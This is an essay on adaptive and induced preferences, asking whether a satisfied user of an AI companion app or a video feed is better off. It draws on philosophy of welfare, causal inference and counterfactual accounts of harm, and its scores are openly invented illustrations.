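# Adaptive preferences and the welfare a technology's user would otherwise have had

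## How a satisfied user can be worse off than they would have been

An adaptive preference is a preference that has shifted to fit the options a person has. The fox in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes*, for example, stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach. Such preferences trouble philosophers and welfare economists because both often judge how well a life goes by whether the person gets what they want, and people who want less are easier to satisfy. Similarly, a product that people use every day can change what they want from a day, so that they end up content with what it gives them, whether or not they are better off than they would have been without it.

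In an invented but ordinary case, Hanna moves to a new city and installs an app for talking to artificial characters. At first it is a game. A year later she talks to one of the characters most evenings, tells it about her day and likes it a great deal. She used to sing in a choir, but when a colleague mentions one nearby, getting to know a room full of people seems like hard work. If someone asks how satisfied she is with her life, she sincerely answers 8 out of 10.

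Real users of such apps do move in Hanna's direction. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversation with chatbot personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. Users who kept up heavier social use reported lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The associations are small, with standardised coefficients of about −0.02 to −0.03 for the path from earlier use through later use to well-being. Later use, time with people and later well-being were also all measured in the same follow-up survey, so people who were seeing less of others for some other reason may have talked to the chatbots more as a result. Everyone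 in the sample had used the product, so the study has no data on how the same people would have fared if they had never used it.

People can also like a product that doesn't benefit other parts of their lives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. But participants in the paper's sycophantic condition reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

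### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. For example, Hanna prefers an evening with her character to an evening at the choir. Economists once treated preference as a by-product of pleasure, so that a person preferred whatever gave them more pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should study only how people rank their options. Preference then became the basic notion, and economists came to treat a person's welfare as the satisfaction of their preferences, which economists could infer from the person's choices.

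Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, whatever the right theory of it is. Satisfaction means the person's own favourable judgement of their life or of a product. Satisfaction is evidence about welfare, and how good that evidence is depends partly on what welfare consists in. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* surveys.

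For hedonists, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Hanna's depends on how pleasant her evenings are and how pleasant the other evenings would have been, whatever she thinks of either. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not just to feel as if they had done them. (Hanna, unlike the machine's user, knows what she is talking to.)

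Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating one. They have more difficulty with desires that a person need not have had. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces, every morning, a very strong desire for more of it. A theorist who simply adds up satisfied desires has to count each morning's dose as a gain. One response is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But this response has difficulty with an orphan raised in a monastery who could work outside as a cook or a gardener, has no conception of either life, and chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, yet he might have had a better life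 outside.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. If friendship is on the list and a chatbot cannot supply it, Hanna's rating of 8 does little to show how well off she is. Critics find this view elitist. Some theorists answer that the items benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them, which makes Hanna's changed preferences relevant to her welfare again.

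Many social scientists set aside the three families of welfare theory and treat life satisfaction as welfare itself. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that this view is a kind of desire theory, in which the desires that count are those about one's whole life. If so, it has the same difficulty as other desire theories with desires that a product has caused.

### The life nobody observes

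Whichever theory is right, answering the question about Hanna means comparing two lives, and she leads only one of them. Statisticians face the same difficulty with any causal effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u as Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), the outcome if u gets the treatment minus the outcome if the same u gets the control c. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

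There are ways round this problem, but each requires an assumption. With a light switch, one can try it off, then on, and use the earlier darkness to infer what the room would be like now with the switch off. This works if the room would have stayed dark anyway and if the first trial leaves the room as it was, a condition Holland calls causal transience. Neither condition fits Hanna well. Hanna as she was when she moved to the city a year ago can't stand in for the never-user, the Hanna who never installed the app, because a year without it would have changed her too. Deleting the app for a month doesn't help much either, because she has already come to like it.

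The other way is to give the treatment to some people at random and compare averages. Researchers can then estimate the average effect across a population, which is enough for many purposes. But an average of +1 might come from half the users gaining 4 and the other half losing 2. Holland says that the average may then be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully researchers have estimated it.

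### Two lives and two sets of preferences

Life U is Hanna's life with the technology, and life N is the life she would have had without it. Life U gives her one set of preferences, P-U, and life N would have given her another, P-N. We can score either life from 0 to 10 by either set, with a higher score meaning that the life goes better by those preferences. The numbers below are invented.

| Standard of judgement | Life U (with the technology) | Life N (without it) | U minus N |
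|---|---|---|---|
| P-U for both lives | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| P-N for both lives | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Each life by its own preferences | 8 | 7 | +1 |

Life U scores 5 higher by P-U, because Hanna the user is glad to be spared the choir evenings. It scores 3 lower by P-N, because the never-user likes her Thursdays with the altos and would find it sad to spend them talking to software. These are single-standard comparisons, which judge both lives by the same set of preferences, and here the choice of set determines which life scores higher. An own-standard comparison judges each life by the preferences the person has in that life. Life U then scores 8 and the other life scores 7, so life U is ahead by 1.

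A satisfaction survey records only the 8. Researchers could also ask Hanna to rate how her life would be without the app, and she might say 3, though she would be guessing about a life she has not led. Nobody can collect the 4 and the 7, because the person who would give those answers does not exist.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, sets out lives and attitudes in a grid of this kind. In one similar example, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he picks. Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt about it had they never led it. He therefore favours the own-standard comparison, by which Hanna is slightly better off with the app. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, criticises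 the parallel rule for the stages of a single life, arguing that if a young woman really minds what her older self will own, it looks arbitrary to leave that out of how well off she is when young. Other rules would weight the four scores differently.

The margin of 1 is also the least robust figure in the table. Each single-standard comparison uses one set of preferences, but the own-standard comparison sets a P-U score against a P-N score and so needs a common scale. Raising the P-N scores by a fifth makes them 4.8 and 8.4. The never-user still ranks the two lives as before, but life N now scores 0.4 higher in the own-standard comparison. Bykvist accepts that his view requires comparing how strongly different possible selves favour their lives, but replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that one person loves her partner more than another loves his, even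 if they disagree about what makes the comparison true.

Suppose researchers could avoid Holland's problem by splitting Hanna in two, giving one copy the app, and asking both a year later how satisfied they are. If both copies use the scale in the same way, they answer 8 and 7. So a perfect experiment with satisfaction as its outcome yields the own-standard difference of 1. A larger sample or a longer follow-up would not turn that into the +5 or the −3.

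### From satisfied users to a beneficial technology

Someone who defends a product by pointing to its satisfied users relies on an argument with more steps than it appears to have:

1. Users are satisfied with their lives.
2. Their satisfaction is good evidence of their welfare.
3. Without the technology their welfare would have been lower.
4. The life "without the technology" in premise 3 is the right one to compare with.

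Therefore the technology benefits them.

A user survey supports premise 1, but premise 3 is about the unobserved life and can fail even if nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose P-U and P-N are identical, and life U scores 8 and life N scores 9 on both. Hanna is then content but worse off than she would have been, and her answers don't show this. This gap in the evidence is at least a familiar kind, and experiments and careful comparisons can narrow it for populations, even if not for Hanna individually.

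Premise 4 depends on an unstated choice of baseline, the alternative to which the user's actual life is compared. Without the app, Hanna might have joined the choir, watched television alone, or installed a competitor's app. Or perhaps nobody would have had such an app, in which case her colleagues would have had more free evenings too. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the app can, without contradiction, leave Hanna better off than television would have and worse off than the choir would have. Data can show how each alternative would have gone, but which one matters depends on whether the question is if Hanna was wise to install the app or if the world is better for having it.

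Preferences enter the argument at Premise 2. A diner's praise is evidence about the cook because the cook did not also shape the diner's taste. If the app has moved Hanna from P-N to P-U, it has shaped some of the preferences by which she judges her life, so her 8 reflects both how life U goes and how far her standard has shifted. By the preferences she would otherwise have had, the same life scores 4. Observing the missing life would not close this gap. If Hanna and the never-user both saw a complete and accurate record of both lives, then on the numbers above one would score life N at 3 and the other at 7, with neither mistaken about the facts. A hedonist can set this disagreement aside and count the pleasure in each life, but a desire theorist has to say whose desires count.

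None of this shows that the change in Hanna's preferences harmed her. A music student could have the same numbers in the table. After three years of lessons, she strongly prefers a life with string quartets to one without them (8 against 3). Had she never started, she would have thought the practising tedious and much preferred her free evenings (4 against 7). Yet hardly anyone would say the lessons harmed her. Becoming a parent and being cured of a disability also change people's standards, and Bykvist, in a later paper, lists both among the events that typically alter a person's fundamental attitudes.

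Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They draw on an account of autonomy that accepts learning and the deliberate shaping of one's own character but rejects induced addiction and subliminal influence, which prevent people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. We can't tell from the four scores whether Hanna found out over the year that she never much enjoyed choirs or the app's designers tuned it to keep her talking. Franklin and colleagues also give weight to meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. The year with the app gave Hanna a change she wanted if she moved to the city hoping to need company less, but not if she hoped to make friends there.

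## What makes a preference adaptive

Hanna stopped wanting to sing in a choir while choirs were still open to her. The philosophers who first wrote about adaptive preferences had a different situation in mind, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it. They disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such a preference, and their definitions give different results in four cases.

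In the first case, Elster's fox calls the grapes sour after failing to reach them. In the second, a widow in Bengal in 1944, just after a famine, is badly undernourished but says her health is fine. In the third, a pensioner who can no longer afford to travel sets out to enjoy long walks and library books, and after a year she does. In the fourth, Marek installs a video app for the football results. Between the goals, the feed shows him short clips of people restoring old furniture, a subject he has never thought about, and by spring he opens the app mainly for the furniture.

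### Elster's fox

Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" as part of a criticism of utilitarianism. In *Sour Grapes* (1983) he asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may already have shaped the wants. For a utilitarian, keeping the fox in the fable from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks them sour anyway. Elster answers that the fox thinks them sour because he is convinced that he won't get them, so it is hard to defend the allocation by pointing to a preference that the allocation produced.

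The fox in the fable may have come to believe something false about the grapes, and then one bite would correct the belief. He may instead have lost his taste for grapes, in which case he has made no mistake about them and a bite might change nothing. Hanna's case is closer to the second reading, because she can know all the facts about choirs and still not want to go.

Elster describes the fox's change as a purely causal process that happens without his awareness. He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person sees that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. The pensioner is a character planner, and Elster doesn't object to what she does. He notes that adaptation, unlike planning, tends to make people give up more than they need to, and that it usually works by downgrading what they can't have. A planner more often learns to appreciate what she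 has, so the pensioner doesn't have to persuade herself that Rome is overrated.

Whether the widow has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense depends on how she became content, which her answer to a survey can't show. Elster's definition requires that a person acquire the preference because they think something else is unavailable. Marek did not acquire his new taste that way, though it also grew without his noticing.

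In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three ways of separating the fox from the pensioner in Elster's text and argues that none of them works. Having causes can't be what makes the fox's change bad, because the pensioner's change has causes too. Nor can being unconscious, because people rarely plan to get hungry or sleepy, and there is nothing bad about that. Elster's third suggestion is that drives shape the fox's preference while meta-preferences shape the pensioner's. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife brought up to obey. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If her wish to be obedient prevails, a meta-preference has shaped her wants, as in character planning. But she may wish to be obedient only because her society offers an independent woman so little, and then the meta-preference is itself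 a case of sour grapes.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn keeps the idea that the fox is unaware of the process that shapes its preference, and makes it more precise. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. A person decides for herself if she would, on reflection, judge her aims to be valuable, and if nothing subverts that reflection. Covert influence subverts it. An influence is covert when it can explain a person's preference only while she is unaware that it does.

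The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are too high to reach. Hunger usually has unconscious causes, but it isn't covert, because a person can know why she is hungry and stay hungry. The pensioner also knows what she is doing and why.

This definition doesn't require a shortage of options, so it also applies to advertising. Colburn borrows a case from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience goes into the interval wanting some. If the manager then tells them about the frames, the frames can no longer fully explain why they want ice cream. Each person either finds a reason of her own for wanting it or disowns the desire, which becomes an unwanted craving. Crisp thinks that much ordinary advertising works similarly. An advertisement may link a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious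 desire for adventure, and customers would laugh if it stated the link openly.

One could test Marek the same way by telling him how the feed chooses clips and what its designers do to keep him watching. If he really does watch because he likes seeing broken things mended, as he says, learning about the feed won't weaken his preference. But he may be telling himself that he might restore a chair one day, when in fact he opens the app out of habit whenever he is bored. In that case, he may lose the preference once he hears the explanation. The test can mislead, since people are good at finding new reasons for what they already want.

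Colburn also allows that someone may openly decide to put herself in the hands of an expert in covert persuasion. A person who installs an app to make herself like running can therefore be planning her character even if she never learns how the app does it.

The widow is more of a problem for this account. Suppose she says that there is no doctor and not much food, and that one gets used to it. An outsider would give the same explanation, so nothing is covert, and on this account nothing is wrong with her preference. Yet she is just as hungry as a neighbour who has deceived herself. Colburn accepts that something may still be wrong with such a person's situation, but explaining what it is requires another theory.

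### Contentment as a measure of deprivation

Amartya Sen was interested in adaptation because it can distort measures of wellbeing. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (Robeyns, LibreTexts) quotes his remark that a person who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still score high on happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) reports figures Sen used from India in 1944, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, against 2.5 per cent of widows, although the widows were more malnourished. An official who allocated doctors by these answers would send nearly all of them to the men. Sen and others therefore assess people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be things, such as being well nourished.

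The widows were asked about their health, not about what they wanted. They may have wished to be well as much as the men did, but used the word "ill" only for something worse. Sen's point holds either way, because their lack of complaints did not mean they needed nothing. It applies to the pensioner too. She adapted knowingly, but a satisfaction survey would still not show that she can't afford a train ticket. Elster's contrast between adaptation and character planning therefore makes no difference to someone who wants to measure deprivation.

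Martha Nussbaum, who turned the capability approach into a list of opportunities that everyone should have, also doesn't rely on the contrast. As Begon reports, she points out that it is often good for people to give up childhood hopes of becoming the world's best opera singer or basketball player, whether or not they do so consciously. She focuses on what the person ends up wanting. For her, a preference is adaptive if it is for going without something on the list, such as bodily health or emotional attachments, and if injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has produced it. She does not object to an equally habitual preference for having those things. Nussbaum discusses videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women what they could do. She says nobody would have called the result progress if the videos had taught the women to hide in the house all day.

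By this standard the widow's preference is adaptive and the fox's is not, because grapes are not on the list. The pensioner's and Marek's preferences are not adaptive either, unless library books or furniture clips have made one of them stop wanting friends. But the standard risks being circular. Nussbaum hopes to support her list by agreement among people from many cultures. If rejecting an item shows that a person's preferences are unreliable, then only the views of people who already accept the list count.

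Serene Khader's definition, which Robeyns sets out, combines the content of a preference with its history. A preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. We do not think she would have formed it under good conditions.

Khader's definition covers only basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about that than about the good life as a whole. A starving fox who refused food could have an adaptive preference, but a fox who had only felt like some fruit could not. Someone who deliberately trained herself to want too little food could also have one. The pensioner with her library books does not, because she lacks nothing basic. The widow has an adaptive preference if she has come to think that she needs no more food than she gets,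 but she may not if she would like more and gives it to her children.

The third condition depends on what the widow would have been like in better circumstances, which nobody can observe. It is equally hard to know what someone would have been like had they never used Hanna's app. Researchers can at best study other people. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. This suggests that disadvantage affects what young people aim for on average. It doesn't show which school-leavers would otherwise have stayed on, and leaving may be a sound decision for a sixteen-year-old whose family needs the money. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt in this way.

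### Whether adaptation is the fault

Many preferences adapt to people's options without anyone objecting. Suppose every medical school rejects a student, and she trains as a nurse and comes to prefer nursing to medicine. Donald Bruckner defends many preferences of this kind. In his view, many that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and the person's own appraisal distinguishes them from the irrational ones. The nurse's preference passes this test if she stands by it on reflection, whatever first caused it, and the pensioner's passes too.

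It is hard to say how much reflection to require. Bruckner concedes that a person might reflect and still endorse plainly irrational preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, but the widow might well stand by her preference after thinking it over with the knowledge she has.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are bad. A pair of invented cases gives his argument some support. Two women are equally undernourished and equally content. One has got used to having little. The other grew up with plenty and became indifferent to food after reading a book about the saints. If the first woman's contentment is a poor reason to leave her hungry, the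 second woman's seems no better a reason, even though she hasn't adapted to a shortage. The nurse, by contrast, has adapted and seems no worse off.

Adaptation can still make a person's contentment weaker evidence of how their life is going. If the widow would have called herself well on almost any diet, an official can learn little about her diet from her saying so. Similarly, the nurse might have been just as pleased with dentistry. Someone who wants to know how either life is going will have to look at more than the person's contentment. It doesn't follow that either preference is bad or that either life is going poorly.

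### A person's own good and what others owe her

Begon thinks that the dispute has run together two uses of the term. A preference is well-being adaptive if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her own interests, so that she would be better off if she dropped it and got what she would then want. A preference is justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. Begon's examples show that a preference can be either, both or neither:

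| Person | Poor guide to their own good? | Poor guide to what others owe them? |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim who has grown attached to the kidnapper and doesn't want to leave | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who scorns the grapes | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | No, given her situation | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

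Begon is most interested in the widow, whose choice makes sense whether she cares more about her children than about herself or expects them to look after her later. A government that took her choice as a reason to give her less food would still wrong her. Begon (2020) adds in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that both kinds of adaptive preference fall short of autonomy, but only the well-being kind is irrational.

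Begon judges whether a preference is justice adaptive by whether the person had the relevant opportunity when she formed it. If someone joins a religious order, well informed and with other lives open to her, her preference is good evidence of how much material comfort matters. A woman in a patriarchal society may want equally little, but her preference is not good evidence if she has never had the chance of more. This test avoids Nussbaum's circularity because the person must have had the opportunity but need not value it.

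Which opportunities count depends on what people can reasonably expect at the time. A sixteenth-century villager might have had the same poor health and low expectations as the widow, but his preference would not be justice adaptive if his health was as good as anyone could then reasonably expect. By 1944, the widow was entitled to better health.

Marek resembles the listener in another of Begon's examples, who prefers the music he happens to have heard. Such a preference may be well-being adaptive if the listener doesn't know why he has it and would be better off with something else. Neither this preference nor the pensioner's liking for walks is a concern of justice.

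### Who gets to apply the label

Disabled people often say that they are happy and would not want to be non-disabled, and others often don't believe them. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability and adaptive preference* that the capability approach encourages this disbelief. If a physical disability is the absence of a basic good, then a disabled person who prefers her life as it is prefers something worse. Others can then dismiss her testimony as a way of coping. But this assumes that her life is worse, which is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, someone who thought it worse to be gay or female could dismiss the testimony of any gay person or any woman who said they were happy.

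In a later book, Barnes links the habit to testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credence out of prejudice. She still allows doubts about a kidnap victim or an abused spouse, whose preferences arise from a wrong that somebody did to them. But she considers disability, like sex or sexuality, a fact about the person.

Begon replies that deaf and blind people do not lack the capability to use their senses, since a dignified life doesn't require all five. When they lack other capabilities, such as meaningful work or a good education, it is usually because other people designed society for themselves. This reply doesn't cover conditions such as chronic pain and severe paralysis. If someone in chronic pain held that a good life doesn't require freedom from pain, Begon would not use that view to decide what everyone else is entitled to, but would accept that the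 person may be a reliable judge of her own interests.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, doubts that the comparison with gay people and women settles the matter. A sceptic who doesn't think it worse to be gay has no reason to explain away gay people's testimony, and will use the argument only where she believes the life is worse. Marsh also questions Barnes's argument that people have misjudged the lives of minorities before and should be slow to do so again. Hermits who don't want human company are a minority too, but many people who accept Barnes's argument would still think the hermits are missing something.

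Marsh then separates two kinds of claim that are easily confused. When a deaf woman says she is happy and values being deaf, her experience makes her a far better judge than a stranger. When she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has not led. Marsh makes the same kind of comparison when he says he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota. He feels confident of this but admits that he probably doesn't know. A hearing man who is sure he would have been less happy deaf is in no better position to know. Hanna's guess of 3 for life without the app has the same weakness, and so would her sister's certainty that the app had ruined her.

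Marsh thinks the better argument for trusting disabled people is that people in general adapt, so anyone who discounts disabled people's satisfaction because they have adapted ought to discount their own as well. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither the autonomy account nor the well-being account supports a blanket claim that adaptation distorts how disabled people judge their lives.

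A critic who wants to call someone's preference adaptive, and not just disagree with it, has to identify the missing option or hidden influence and give evidence that it produced the preference. Finding the preference strange is not evidence of this. She should also say whether she doubts the preference as a guide to the person's own good or to what others owe the person, and she should hold the preferences she shares to the same standard.

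Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns against. An outsider may attribute to psychology what is really due to a lack of choices, misread a trade-off between two goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Khader recommends that development workers talk to the people concerned before they decide anything, which is the obvious way to catch such mistakes. But this works only if the critic lets the answers count against the diagnosis, rather than taking a woman's agreement as proof that she sees clearly and her disagreement as proof that she has adapted.

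### Options that a product adds

Marek's fondness for furniture clips is an induced preference, meaning that a product or another agent caused it, whether or not his options were narrow. In the classic cases, a person's desire for something fades when it is unavailable, whereas Marek developed a new desire when he gained a new option. Acquiring a preference this way isn't bad in itself, since music lessons can have the same effect.

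Someone who judges welfare by satisfied wants can overlook the fox's loss, because he no longer minds it, and can credit Marek with a gain he hasn't had, as with Parfit's drug. Giving the fox a ladder is a natural check, since he may turn out to have wanted the grapes all along. If someone takes the app away from Marek, he may well miss it, but that would only confirm that he wanted it, which nobody doubted.

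Elster's definition excludes Marek, as does any other definition that traces the preference to a missing option. Khader's could include him only if the clips had damaged something basic, such as his sleep or friendships, and the feed itself counted as a bad condition for forming preferences, since nothing else about his circumstances was bad. Nussbaum's could include him only if he had come to reject something on her list.

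Colburn's notion of covert influence fits Marek's case best, because an influence can be hidden from someone no matter how many options they have. Begon's well-being adaptive preferences can also include Marek's, as the example of the music listener shows, and Bruckner's test could be applied to any preference. If Dorsey is right, it matters little whether Marek's preference counts as adaptive, because the widow's case is troubling for reasons other than adaptation.

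A product that adds one option can eventually remove others. In her first month in the city, Hanna could have joined the choir fairly easily. After a year of evenings with her character, she is out of practice with strangers, and if enough of her neighbours spend their evenings the same way, the choir may close for lack of singers. Suppose she then decides that choirs were never much fun. Her liking for the character is still an induced preference, but her new view of choirs is adaptive, like the fox's view of the grapes he couldn't reach.

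## Choosing what to compare the user's life with

Calling Hanna's new preferences induced or adaptive doesn't settle whether the app harmed her. On the most popular philosophical account of harm, that depends on how her life would have gone otherwise. Nathan Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends this account, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. (He is no relation to the app's user.)

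An event harms a person overall if and only if her life goes worse than it would have gone had the event not happened. It benefits her if her life goes better, and the size of the harm or benefit is the difference in how well the two lives go. The other life is the one she has in the closest possible world without the event, meaning a course of history that lacks the event but otherwise resembles the actual one as much as possible. Holland's definition of a causal effect has the same form, so a harm is a negative causal effect on welfare.

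The word "overall" matters because one event can both help and harm a person. Surgery that saves a patient's life harms her in one respect, since the surgeon cuts her open, but benefits her overall. Similarly, the app might make Hanna sleep less and still leave her better off.

### When something worse would have happened anyway

An account that measures harm against what would otherwise have happened has trouble with pre-emption, where one bad event prevents another. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so on this account the heart attack did him no overall harm. Nathan Hanna accepts this, and suggests it sounds wrong because the heart attack did harm Batman in some respects. It hurt, and it belongs to a group of events that together deprived him of his future. But if Batman had known about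 the cannonball, he would have had little reason to mind which of them killed him, unless one was more painful. Similarly, if a user would otherwise have installed a rival's equally absorbing app that evening, installing this one did her no overall harm, even if the two apps together kept her from going to choir.

Alastair Norcross's version is harder to accept. A man called Knight, furious with a philosopher, chokes him. Without the restraint he learned in anger management, Knight would have dismembered the philosopher. By the definition above, the choking benefits the victim. Similarly, suppose a technology company was ready to release a feed that keeps people up until three in the morning, but releases one that keeps them up until one. By the same definition, the milder feed benefits its users, but only because the company had been ready to release the worse one.

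Nathan Hanna's solution for free acts is to compare the victim's life with what it would have been in the closest world where the agent doesn't freely do that type of thing at all. The agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight's most fundamental intention is to hurt the philosopher, and he restrains himself only in how he does it, so the philosopher's life should be compared with one in which Knight leaves him alone. If the company's basic aim is to keep people watching however much it harms them, its users should be compared with people it never tried to keep watching. This is harder to apply to a company than to Knight, since a company's staff may have many aims and disagree about which is basic.

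Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, draws a more general lesson that a baseline should be neutral. If the baseline is itself a harm, an agent can improve on it and still do harm. Immerman prefers to ask how the victim would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them. Another option is to compare the victim's life with how it would have gone had the agent met his moral obligations and done no more, but this would miss some harms. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler has met his obligations and still harmed the dog.

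Comparing the user's life with one in which the agent did nothing also has problems when the agent does several things at once. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg 2025) gives an example in which Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to him, Brian would have avoided the kick, so Immerman's account implies that the singing harmed him. Apps usually do several things at once. If autoplay makes Hanna lose two hours of sleep and a bedtime reminder gives her back half an hour, comparing her life with the app to her life without it makes the reminder look harmful. Anyone judging the reminder should compare the app with and without it.

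### Failing to benefit

In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs. The account therefore seems to imply that Batman harmed Robin, but most people would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour.

Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) replies that whether Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs depends on how close the better outcome was. Someone who keeps a present for selfish reasons was perhaps never likely to give it away, and if so, his change of mind made no difference. Nathan Hanna agrees about such cases but thinks that Batman may have harmed Robin a little. If the Joker harmed Robin by preventing the gift, he did so only through Batman's change of mind, which had the same effect on Robin. Hanna suggests that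 people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they think it is wrong, and Batman was free to keep his own clubs.

Suppose Hanna's app could have included a list of local clubs and choirs. If the designers had tested the list and a manager cut it the day before release, the possible world in which Hanna sees it is close to the actual one, and cutting it made her worse off. If someone suggested the list at a meeting and nobody took it up, perhaps no event made her worse off, even though a better app was possible.

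### Comparing her with her earlier self

One could avoid guessing about other possible lives by comparing Hanna with how she was before. Researchers can observe both states, which is a large part of the appeal. Immerman objects with the case of a patient whose disease is getting worse and whose doctor gives her a treatment that slows it. She is worse off after the treatment than before it, but because of the disease. A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the disease.

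Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the earlier-state comparison by distinguishing suffering harm from being harmed by someone. The patient suffers harm because she is worse off than she was, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed her. Unruh is more troubled by the case of someone born with a painful condition who has never been better off. She therefore holds that a person suffers harm if their life contains things that are bad in themselves, such as pain, or if they have less of what makes life good than they had before.

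Unruh makes the defence work by no longer claiming to identify who or what caused the harm. The defence can help someone judge whether Hanna is doing badly and needs help, but it can't show what the app did, since a year in the city would have changed her anyway.

### How far back to make the change

The phrase "if she hadn't used the app" is still ambiguous. McMahan raises the same difficulty in *Death and the Value of Life* with the case of Mort, a thirty-year-old who dies of cancer. If Mort had avoided only the haemorrhage that killed him, he would have lived a few more days in agony, so his death was perhaps a good thing, but if he had never had cancer, he would have lived for decades, so his death was a tragedy.

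Always comparing the user's life with the one that the smallest change would have produced doesn't solve the problem. McMahan describes a cavalry officer whom Ivan shoots, but whom Boris would otherwise have shot a few seconds later. The smallest change that removes Ivan's bullet gives the officer only those few seconds, yet McMahan finds it unacceptable to say that the officer's death was hardly a misfortune. McMahan looks for a single comparison that gives an overall verdict in every case.

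*Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a discussion of McMahan's later work, suggests that cases like Mort's may have no single correct comparison, and that different comparisons suit different purposes. Norcross goes further, holding that there is no deeper fact about whether an act harmed anyone. The act is better for someone than one alternative and worse than another, and context determines which alternative people have in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a middle position, holding that a situation raises certain questions about what is good for a person, and that only some alternatives are directly relevant to those questions.

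Accepting several comparisons is easier with a technology than with a death, because different people have different decisions to make about the technology.

### Five baselines for one app

Each life below is scored by the preferences Hanna has in it. All six scores are invented. The 8 for her life with the app and the 7 for the never-user come from the earlier table.

| Baseline | Score | Life with the app (8) minus baseline | Question it answers |
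|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna just before she installed the app | 6 | +2 | Has her life improved? |
| Hanna if she stops now | 5 | +3 | Should she quit? |
| The never-user | 7 | +1 | Was it wise to start? |
| Hanna with a better-designed version | 9 | −1 | How should the company design it? |
| Hanna in a world where nobody has such apps | 8.5 | −0.5 | Should the government permit it? |

The app makes Hanna better off on three of these baselines and worse off on two, so a company could truthfully advertise the +3 while a campaigner truthfully complained about the −0.5.

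The app accounts for only one point of Hanna's +2. The never-user scores 7, so she would have gained the other point by settling into the city without it.

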